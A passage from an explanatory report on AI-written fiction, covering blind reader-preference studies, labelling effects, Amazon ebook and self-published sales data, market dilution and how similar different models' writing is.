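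A single AI author of everything therefore looks unlikely as long as tastes differ and rival models are close in quality. A handful of providers could still write most of what people read, and having several providers does not guarantee several kinds of writing. Bommasani and colleagues found that separately built systems failed the same people more often when they shared training data. Results for systems built from one shared model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Outcomes were more alike when developers added a thin new layer to an unchanged model than when they retrained the model itself. The study tested classification systems rather than fiction writing, but a thousand specialised fiction services built on one downloadable model could likewise differ a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much each retrained it.

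## Do readers judge AI writing to be better than human writing?

How much of a market AI books can win depends on how good readers think the books are. Researchers usually measure this with blind tests, in which people judge texts without knowing who wrote them. A blind test comes close to the fair comparison that Adler asked for, because readers can't rate a story higher for being by a famous novelist. It also removes fame, one of that novelist's main advantages in a real bookshop.

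### Imitating fifty authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and human writers to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative writing programmes, earned $75 per passage and had no deadline. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

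People and models worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what happens in one of the author's passages. They didn't have to invent a plot or characters, so the test mainly measures how well a writer turns a given scene into prose.

Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the imitation that better captured its style. The judges were the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 general readers with college degrees. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

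For the second part of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to write each excerpt from its description. They left out the passages that the test would use.

The results take the form of odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If AI passages win 70 of 100 comparisons, their odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and the odds for the human passages are 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A ratio above 1 means that readers preferred AI, and a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human writers. If *p* is the share of comparisons that AI wins, then

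odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]².

Because of the square, the ratios can look more lopsided than the choices behind them, so the table also gives *p*.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of wins | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
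| General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models had only the instructions, trained readers chose the human passage for quality almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI, though trained readers preferred it only slightly on quality, in about 52 to 63 percent of comparisons (95 percent confidence interval). The two parts of the study differed in more than fine-tuning, since the first used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors. But for 24 of those 30 authors, AI won more often on quality with fine-tuning than without it.

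Fine-tuning seems to have removed features of AI writing that trained readers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first part of the study, trained readers chose a passage less often the more likely Pangram rated it to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that link. General readers did not avoid such passages in the same way.

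Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81 per author. The trained writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 buys raw text in short pieces, which somebody would still have to plan, join and edit.

The human competitors were also imitators, so readers who preferred an AI imitation of Margaret Atwood to a trained writer's were not comparing it with Atwood's own work. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Meta, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI books would take few readers from established authors such as Agatha Christie, but might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results point the other way, because readers liked imitations of authors whose distinctive voices were supposed to protect them. But the judge was relying on readers' loyalty to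 established authors, which a blind test can't measure because it hides the author's name. If Chhabria is right, AI could make sales more concentrated among famous human authors.

### Do readers agree about what is good?

In Rosen's model, everybody agrees which book is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much their readers agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On quality, general readers had a kappa of 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers comparing the same pair of passages picked the same one about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 51 percent expected by chance. Trained readers had a kappa of 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, where they agreed about 84 percent of the time.

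Trained readers chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time and mostly agreed about each pair, so they judged some fine-tuned passages clearly better than the human ones and others clearly worse. General readers chose AI more often, 70 percent of the time, but disagreed with one another about the typical pair.

Such low agreement could mean that readers' tastes differ, or that many readers saw little difference and largely guessed. Asking the same people about the same pairs a week later would help show which, since tastes should be more stable than guesses. If tastes differ, no single text is best, although one model could still supply a different favourite to each reader. If readers were guessing, quality will have little effect on whether they choose AI or human writing, and price, advertising and what other people are reading will matter more.

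The 70 percent figure also gives a rough value for the logit model. A book that wins 70 percent of comparisons attracts 2.33 times as many readers as its rival, which corresponds to a shared value 0.85 higher. In the earlier niche of 1,000 human-written books with a value of 0, a single AI book needed a value of 7 to win half the readers, which means beating any given human book in 99.9 percent of comparisons. With a value of 0.85, it wins about 0.2 percent of the readers, too few to make it a superstar title.

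AI could still become the dominant source of books. In the plain logit model, 9,000 AI books of value 0.85 would get 95 percent of readers. If readers find AI books much more alike than human ones, with the λ values of 0.2 and 0.5 used before, the share drops to 31 percent. Both figures assume that people would choose whole books the way they choose between short passages, which may not be true.

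### Whole short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested readers on complete stories in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). The Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*Beijing News*, 2026) describes the design. The study used three stories by human authors and an AI model's version of each. Each of 1,682 readers read one story. Half were told correctly whether a human or an AI had written it, and the other half were told the opposite.

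Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated AI stories 6 percent higher than human stories for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written an AI story raised its rating by a further 3 percent. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed were written by humans.

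With about 280 readers per story, the study gives a good estimate of how much people like these six stories. It is much weaker evidence about AI and human stories in general, because more readers don't make up for having only three pairs. If AI and human writers were equally good on average, and so equally likely to win any given pair, AI would still win all three one time in eight by chance. A weak choice of human stories could have the same effect. This problem affects the finding about labels less, because the researchers could compare ratings of the same story under two different labels.

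About 900 other people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each one. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other, which Sears and Weisberg regard as no better than chance. People who considered themselves experts on AI did better than those who didn't, but Holloway points out in *News Summary* that people who considered themselves experts on literature did not. This can be consistent with the strong dislike of prompted AI text among Chakrabarty's trained readers, because calling yourself well read is much easier than getting into the Iowa Writers' Workshop, and a reader can dislike a passage without suspecting a machine wrote it.

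Sears and Weisberg think readers may have preferred the AI stories because they were clearer and stated their themes more openly. Human stories more often left readers to work out the meaning from the characters and plot. A preference for easily understood text could also affect the ratings that providers use to train their models.

Smaller tests give similar results. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, among the best-known Italian novelists of the twentieth century. They rated the AI stories slightly higher. This is one of the few tests that compare AI with a famous author rather than with somebody imitating one, but one Moravia story and 20 readers are too few to establish much.

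The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a larger contest on a blog in August 2025, in which 964 people voted on four stories by established authors and four by AI, each about 350 words long. The voters preferred the AI stories on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author*. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a commentary on the contest, identifies the model as ChatGPT 5 and reports that the voters, as a group, correctly guessed who wrote only three of the eight stories.

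Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, warns against reading too much into the results, since the human authors normally write long series and flash fiction is where AI does best. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*, a review of one flash-fiction test, describes one of the AI stories as competent but dull and finds the human entries no better. An AI model that beats weak human entries may still be far behind the best published fiction.

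The largest test was a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, taken by more than 86,000 people. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54 percent preferred the AI passages.

### Poems, personal stories and science

Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment that compared poems by some of the most admired poets in English with a chatbot's imitations. Readers who didn't know who wrote the poems rated the chatbot's higher on average. Older poems may be at a disadvantage because they can be hard to follow on a first reading, while a chatbot's imitations are usually easier.

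For personal stories, the result depends on whether the AI writes for the particular reader. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people described their own experiences and read other stories. They felt less empathy for AI stories from a ready-made collection than for human stories (average scores of 3.83 and 4.01). When ChatGPT wrote a new story based on what the reader had just described, the AI story scored 4.30 and the human one 3.96. Telling readers who the author was removed most of that lead. The experiment used early models, but it supports the idea that AI writing tailored to a reader can win over people who would not be won over by the same model's general writing.

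Tests of non-fiction have used newer models, though mostly to see whether experts can recognise AI text. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists read 60 abstracts. Each of 15 published studies had one human abstract and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists recognised 62 percent of the human abstracts as human and 49 percent of the AI abstracts as AI, including only 40 percent of Claude's. Abstracts are among the easiest kinds of writing to imitate, because they follow a strict format and report results that someone else has obtained.

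### When readers know that AI wrote it

Many experiments have found that people rate writing lower when they believe AI wrote it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) found this even when a person had written the story. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted despite attempts to reduce it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that believing an AI had written a story made readers less absorbed in it when it was contemporary fiction, but not when it was science fiction.

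*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested the effect of the author label alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two cheerful stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one of them. A third of the participants saw a human author's name on the story, a third saw Claude's, and the rest saw no name. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. With 254 readers in the analysis, differences this small could easily be chance. But the gap between the human and AI labels is about 4 percent, close to the 3 percent in the Villanova study, so both results are compatible with the same small penalty for the AI label.

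The label had a far larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was by an AI. That correlation doesn't prove that apparent effort makes a story more enjoyable, because someone who likes a story may assume it took longer to write.

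The label's effect also varied with readers' opinions of AI. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it carried a human name, while the label made little difference to those who liked AI. Openly labelled AI books might therefore lose one part of the audience almost entirely and keep the rest, which would leave room for human authors even if the average penalty is close to zero. Some readers won't notice the label, though. Of the 300 participants, 43 could not correctly identify the stated author, although the name had appeared directly above a very short text.

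Under Rosen's price formula, a 3 percent penalty might matter little. If a 3 percent lower rating means 3 percent lower quality, the book of quality 20 that sold for $10 would count as quality 19.4. It would sell for $9.40, so an AI author could make up for the label with a 60-cent discount.

People's behaviour towards a labelled story also differs from what they say about it. In an article that BahamasB2B reposted as *Who Wrote It Better?*, researchers describe asking GPT-4 for a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Readers said they preferred human stories, but most spent just as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as AI-written. They could still start avoiding AI authors later, especially if they come to associate the label with poor books.

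Labels may also appear without an author's consent. A writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models, given a simple prompt and no special training, now identify AI text about as well as specialised detectors. Readers who can't tell the difference could then ask a chatbot. Text from fine-tuned models may be harder to catch, since Pangram flagged only 3 percent of it in the Chakrabarty study.

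### From a page to a novel

All the fiction tests above used texts short enough to read in one sitting, but novels make up much of the fiction market. Lawrence thinks AI writing starts to deteriorate as it gets longer. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise wrote that models could not yet sustain plot, theme and quality over many thousands of words, but expected this to change. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool for storytellers, lists human writers' complaints about AI drafts, including repetition, clichés, missing subtext and predictable, moralising endings. It also notes that newer models seem to write better.

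Most of these faults matter more in a long book. A reader may not notice a stock phrase once in 450 words, but will notice it in every chapter. An obvious theme makes a short story easy to follow but can make a novel tedious. The same applies to reading many books. Each participant in the main Villanova experiment read only one story, so it didn't test whether people would still prefer AI stories after reading twenty.

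In most of these tests, general readers of short prose found AI writing at least as good as the human writing it was compared with, and often liked it somewhat more. This was true of models from 2024, so current ones probably do better. Trained readers preferred AI writing only after the model had learned from a particular author's complete works, so its success is partly due to that author. The evidence for poetry comes from readers judging imitations, and the evidence for scientific abstracts shows that AI can pass as human, not that readers prefer it. For novels, the claim that AI is the best available author is still a forecast.

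Buyers may not choose AI writing even where readers prefer it in blind tests. Holloway notes that among more than 14,000 self-published titles, those with signs of AI text sold fewer copies than the human-written ones.

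## Has AI writing concentrated the book market?

On Amazon, books containing AI text now make up a large share of new titles but a much smaller share of what people read. Two studies measured this with the same AI detector, Pangram. Reimers and Waldfogel cover ebooks of every kind. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows daily sales of self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers. Three members of that team also ran the fifty-author imitation test.

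### The flood of new ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon's search pages and found about 100,000 a month in 2020 and 2021 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. To find out how many contained AI text, they drew a random sample of more than 330,000 titles and ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of them through the AI detector Pangram. They counted a book as containing AI text if Pangram flagged any part of its preview.

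| Year | New ebooks | Without AI text | With AI text | AI share of titles | AI share of readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | almost none | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2023 | 1.8 million | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 23% | 1% |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 34% | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 53% | 12% |

The share of titles with detected AI text rose during 2025 and passed 60 percent before the end of the year. Two checks suggest the detector is roughly accurate. It flagged almost no books released before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Amazon's own totals, which don't depend on any detector, rose by 1.8 million between 2022 and 2025, close to the 1.6 million books with detected AI text.

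The readership column is inferred from the estimate that AI books raised readers' benefit by 7.2 percent in 2025. That estimate uses a nested logit model with λ = 0.557. In the model, AI books with a share *a* of readership raise the benefit by a factor of about 1 / (1 − *a*)^0.557, so a 7.2 percent gain implies a share of about 12 percent. Readership here means a book's number of Amazon ratings, adjusted for the book's age.

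The gain is less certain than the share, ranging from 3.2 to 9.8 percent with other values of λ. The model also gives AI and human books the same λ, so it overstates the gain if AI books are more alike than human books are.

On the 2025 figures, concentration of source looks high in the catalogue and much lower in what people read.

Growth on Amazon also varied by genre. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and fivefold in self-help. They tripled in romance but grew by only 30 percent in Amazon's general literature and fiction category. Outside Amazon, the increase came later. Publishers and authors registered fewer books with ISBNs, the standard book numbers, in 2024 than in 2023. But Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count of more than 3.5 million self-published American titles with ISBNs in 2025, 39 percent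 more than the year before.

To see whether the growth in new releases produced any hits, Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books released in each category and month by readership. In the categories where releases grew fastest, books ranked below about 200th attracted more readers than books at the same rank had before. The 1,000th most popular travel book of the month, for example, would now have more readers than its earlier counterpart. They found no such improvement among the top 200. Up to the end of 2025, then, AI had mostly added books of middling popularity rather than the hits that would indicate a superstar effect.

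### Why AI books find fewer readers

In the detection sample, human-written books had an average of 82 ratings, compared with 6 for books containing AI text. Much of that difference is because AI books are newer. Among books of the same category and month, the gap is 61 percent. AI books also had slightly lower star ratings, 4.22 compared with 4.46.

Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, including the author's reputation, the cover and the advertising. Blind tests remove all three, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that general readers in such tests liked AI writing at least as much as human writing.

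Experienced authors have more of these advantages, and they use AI less. Reimers and Waldfogel traced the careers of more than 6,000 authors in eight smaller categories, including romantasy and world history. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by established authors. Among established authors, those with fewer readers before 2023 were more likely to use AI.

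In 2025, books with AI text in these categories had 78 percent fewer ratings than books without it. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 29 percent, a little over a third as large, so most of the difference comes from who uses AI.

Even the 29 percent may not be entirely due to AI. Authors might use AI for the books they care least about, or for a series that was already losing readers. The comparison also leaves out established authors with more than ten books, who include some of the most prolific users of AI.

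The full gap shrank from 89 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in 2025, partly because better authors had begun to use AI. The same-author gap fell from 35 to 29 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this drop to better models, since authors who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one. But the same-author estimates are imprecise, so the six-point change could easily be chance.

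Established authors, meaning those who first published between 2010 and 2022, released books at a steady rate until mid-2023 and at a higher rate from 2024, after adjusting for the usual course of a career. By contrast, several studies that Reimers and Waldfogel cite found that human artists in the markets for stock images and anime-style art produced less after image generators arrived. Some of the extra books probably came from established authors using AI themselves, and book counts don't measure what those authors earned.

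### Sales of self-published fiction

Chakrabarty and colleagues used actual sales figures from a data service that one of the five largest publishers maintains. After excluding titles with almost no sales, they drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, and ended up with 14,419 ebooks. They bought the books, borrowed them from libraries or asked the writers for copies. They then used Pangram to check every chapter for AI text, including text that a preview would miss.

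The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Copies per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25–50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Books with more AI text sold fewer copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues call AI text "substantial" when it makes up more than 25 percent of a book. Books above that threshold were 20 percent of titles in the sample, but 12.1 percent of sales and 11.3 percent of revenue. They were also 10 percent of the best-selling 5 percent of books, half their share of the whole sample. A human author may have written most of a book with 30 percent AI text, so its sales are weak evidence of how well AI writes alone.

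Twenty percent of titles is far below the 53 percent that Reimers and Waldfogel found for 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Counting titles with any amount of AI text raises the share in the fiction sample to 37 percent. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the 53 percent figure includes non-fiction, where AI is more common, and books that nobody buys. The fiction figure also covers 2023 and 2024, when fewer people were publishing AI text.

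In the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text accounted for about 20 percent of sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023, and books with less AI text accounted for another 19 percent. But the sample contains no books released before 2023. Readers can still buy older romances and thrillers, almost all written without AI, so AI's share of all self-published fiction sales must be lower.

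The same caution applies to the weekly Top 25 lists that Chakrabarty and colleagues constructed for each genre. By mid-2026, books with some AI text held about 40 percent of the places. But these lists rank only the sampled books, while Amazon's bestseller lists rank every book. Science fiction made up 3.1 percent of the sample, or about 450 books over more than three years. In the first months of 2023, there might not have been 25 science fiction books to rank, so any that sold at all could have made the list. Later lists were harder to get onto, which makes the rise of AI books more impressive, but a book could still make them without being a bestseller.

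Some AI books became hits. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year, for $643,000 in sales. Each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000 before Amazon's commission. Eight books with substantial AI text, all under one byline, earned $1.7 million.

Futurism, citing an interview in *The New York Times*, reports that the romance novelist Coral Hart used Anthropic's Claude to produce more than 200 novels in a year and published them under 21 pen names. None was a big hit, but together they sold about 50,000 copies, or around 250 per novel. A single successful AI book outsold all 200 of them, but Hart still earned a six-figure sum by publishing so many.

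Few authors are nearly as productive. Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 bylines after their first book with substantial AI text, and 311 (38 percent) then published more books per month than before. Among the 385 that released further books of this kind, 287 (75 percent) did so. That proportion is higher partly because this group leaves out many of those who slowed down or stopped.

### Are AI books taking sales from other authors?

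In the lawsuit against Meta, Judge Chhabria raised the possibility of market dilution, in which a flood of cheap, similar books reduces what existing authors can earn. The American rule of fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, and courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the copied work. Chhabria thought dilution could decide such cases, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, looked for evidence of dilution.

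Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative number of books in their sample grew 38-fold, the number selling in a given quarter 19-fold, and quarterly revenue only 9-fold. These are their most striking numbers but the least informative, because the sample starts with no books in January 2023. If authors released 100 books every quarter, and each sold 80 copies in its first quarter, 20 in its second and none after that, quarterly sales would start at 8,000 and then stay at 10,000. After 13 quarters the catalogue would be 13 times its original size and sales only 1.25 times as high, even though every author had earned the same. A constant rate of release would therefore account for a factor of 13 in the 38-fold growth, and faster releases for the remaining factor of about three.

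Comparing revenue over each book's first 90 days avoids this problem. Average revenue per book, among books that sold at least one copy, was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, and that drop cannot come from weak AI books being counted in the average. This is the best evidence so far that human authors are losing income, although revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell.

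Other things could have caused the fall. Readers may have spent less on these genres or moved to older books. Some may have asked a chatbot for stories instead, which no sales record would show. The group of books without AI text may also have changed. If some popular authors started using a little AI, their books would leave the group and its average would fall, even if no author earned less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general decline by pointing to fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which they treat as one genre. AI text appeared latest and least in this genre, and average revenue from its books without AI text rose by 35 percent. This is consistent with dilution, but a fashion for fantasy would have the same effect, and evidence from one genre is not enough to rule that out.

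They also found that books without AI text held about 88 percent of Top 25 places where AI books were rarest and about 63 percent where they were most common. Part of this difference simply reflects the number of AI books. If AI books are a third of a genre and sell as well as the rest, they will take a third of the places, even if other authors sell as many copies as ever.

In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent of 258 published British novelists said AI had already reduced their income. The lost income includes pay from other work that had supported their novels, so AI can make it harder to live as a novelist even if the novels lose no readers.

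### Can readers gain while authors lose?

Readers can benefit from a larger choice of cheap books even if each author earns less, and authors can publish more books while making less from each. The gains for readers and the steady output of established authors therefore don't rule out dilution.

Reimers and Waldfogel report that the readership of human-written books remained roughly constant through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that revenue per book without AI text fell. The two studies may differ because they cover different kinds of books, but the type of average could matter too. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of readership, which mostly reflects the typical book, while average revenue depends heavily on hits.

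If nine of ten books sell 10 copies each and the tenth sells 10,000, average sales are 1,009. Cutting the tenth book's sales to 5,000 lowers that average by about half, to 509, but lowers the average of the logarithms of sales by only 2 percent. So if AI books took sales mainly from successful human authors, average revenue would fall while the readership of the typical human book hardly changed. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

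Sales become less concentrated if a few human hits lose readers to many AI books, but not if they lose them to a few AI hits. Revenue per book could fall in either case, so a fall doesn't show which has happened. A direct test would compare the share of sales going to, say, the 1,000 best-selling titles each year, including older books. Using a fixed number of titles would avoid the problem with Elberse's percentages, which made the market look more concentrated when unsold books were added.

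### The role of Kindle Unlimited

Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, pay a monthly fee to borrow as many participating books as they like. In genres where more books are in the service, books without AI text have a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate the difference at 8.5 percentage points of sales and 8.4 points of revenue.

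Rosen's price formula helps explain why subscriptions make it easier for new authors, including those who use AI, to find readers. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author and risks only the time it takes to read the first chapter. The advantage Adler describes, of already having a following, may therefore matter less. Gupta and colleagues note that self-publishing platforms sometimes pay authors by the page read. If the total available for these payments is fixed, each page read in an AI book reduces what other authors receive.

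The evidence for this is thin. It covers only eight genres and compares those with the most subscription books to those with the fewest. Readers of these genres may differ in other ways, and romance readers, for instance, may both subscribe more and care less about who wrote a book. The sales data also combine purchases and borrowing, so nobody can use them to check whether AI books do better among subscribers.

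### Phrases from other books

Chakrabarty and colleagues took a step towards measuring how alike the books themselves are by calculating how much of each book consists of rare phrases. They defined a rare phrase as a sequence of at least five words that appears in no more than five books in the Google Books index and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. An example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water".

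| Books | Text made up of rare phrases found in other books |
|---|---|
| Top 200 self-published, substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Top 200 self-published, no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 books that won or were in contention for literary awards | 19.1% |

Among the 50 best-selling books in each self-published group, the gap was wider (45.0 versus 37.7 percent). For books with substantial AI text, the share also rose by 7.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in revenue. Books without AI text showed no clear rise, although the difference between the two trends could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

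This measure does not show a high degree of copying, although Krass describes the result that way in *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Two authors can independently write the same five words, and self-published bestsellers without any AI text have nearly as many of these phrases as the AI books. On this measure, those bestsellers differ four times as much from the award books as from the AI books, which suggests that popular genres share a lot of language whoever writes them.

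Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matching books may themselves be AI-written. If an AI romance shares a phrase with two other AI romances, the models may simply be repeating themselves. The finding is therefore only weak evidence for concentration of content. A stronger test would measure whether AI books are more similar to one another than human books in the same genre are.

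### Traditional publishers

Both studies mostly concern self-publishing, where nobody has to approve a book before it goes on sale. Large publishers choose what they publish, but sometimes choose books that have already sold well online. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette later took it on. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports that the publisher cancelled the American edition in March 2026 after *The New York Times* presented evidence that AI had written much of the book. Ballard denies using AI but, according to *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (For Reading Addicts, 2026), said that an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used it.

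The case shows that a novel suspected of being largely AI-written can get most of the way through a major publisher's selection process, and that discovery can end the book's prospects there, whatever readers thought of it. One case cannot show how common this is. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, argues that the panic among writers online has little to do with what happens at literary agencies and publishing houses.

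### Which models do authors use?

Coral Hart used mainly one company's models to produce romance novels under 21 pen names, so one person's books appear to come from 21 authors. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* reports that Hart conceals the use of AI under the current names. Krass describes another author, Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon, including some that have never sold a copy.

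Surveys give a rough idea of which companies benefit. In April 2025, BookBub's *How Authors Are Thinking About AI* surveyed 1,229 authors, nearly all of whom had self-published. About 45 percent used generative AI. Of these, 85 percent used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 54 percent used Claude, 50 percent used ProWritingAid, an editing program, and three quarters did not tell their readers they used AI.

In *AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), a newer survey of writers, conducted for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters, 42 percent of the 291 fiction authors used AI at least sometimes. Of those, 75 percent used ChatGPT every week, 48 percent used Claude, and 34 percent used Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT figure is lower than in the earlier survey, but this isn't evidence of a decline, because the surveys reached different authors and only the later one asked about weekly use. The newer figure is also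 based on only about 120 AI users.

Both surveys suggest that a few companies supply most of the authors who use AI, and that OpenAI has the most customers. They don't show which companies' models produce the text that ends up in the books. The fiction authors in Bernoff's survey used an average of 3.7 AI tools a week, and only 11 percent used AI each week to produce text that they published without much editing. In BookBub's survey, the most common use was research. If 100 authors all look up facts with ChatGPT and draft their chapters with Claude, all 100 count as ChatGPT users even though ChatGPT wrote none of the text.

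## How similar is the writing of different AI models?

Unless their models write differently, the few companies that supply most authors with AI give readers no more variety than a single company would. Researchers have compared the answers of more than a hundred models, mostly on tasks much shorter than writing a novel, and they disagree about how to interpret the results.

### Two ways to measure likeness

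Developers usually train an embedding model, the software that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual score for embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here |*a*| is the length of *a* drawn as an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

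Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "time is a river" becomes (4, 3), "time is a stream" becomes (3, 4) and "time is a thief" becomes (5, 0). Each arrow has length 5, so the score for any pair is divided by 5 × 5 = 25. River and stream score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, while river and thief score (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 0.8. Arrows at right angles would score 0. Some researchers instead report the distance between two texts, which is 1 minus their similarity.

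The thief scores high in this example although it is a different idea, because both sentences are short metaphors about time. Embedding similarity mixes the idea of a text with its topic, wording and format. To look at ideas alone, researchers can sort the answers by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where *p* is each idea's share of the answers. If four metaphors each make up a quarter of the answers, the effective number is 4. If one makes up 85 percent and the other three 5 percent each, it drops to 1.8, since most readers would only ever see the common one. The result depends on how finely somebody sorts, because river and stream could count as one idea or two.

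### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion, from WildChat, the same ChatGPT conversations that Gupta and colleagues searched for fiction. They had each model answer every prompt 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

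For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, but would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. The researchers called this the Artificial Hivemind and warned that people who keep reading such similar answers might come to think more alike.

### Is 0.8 a high score?

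Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different prompts as a baseline, whose similarity scores are typically between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low. Two blurbs for the same invented religion will be more alike than a blurb and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere, whoever writes them.

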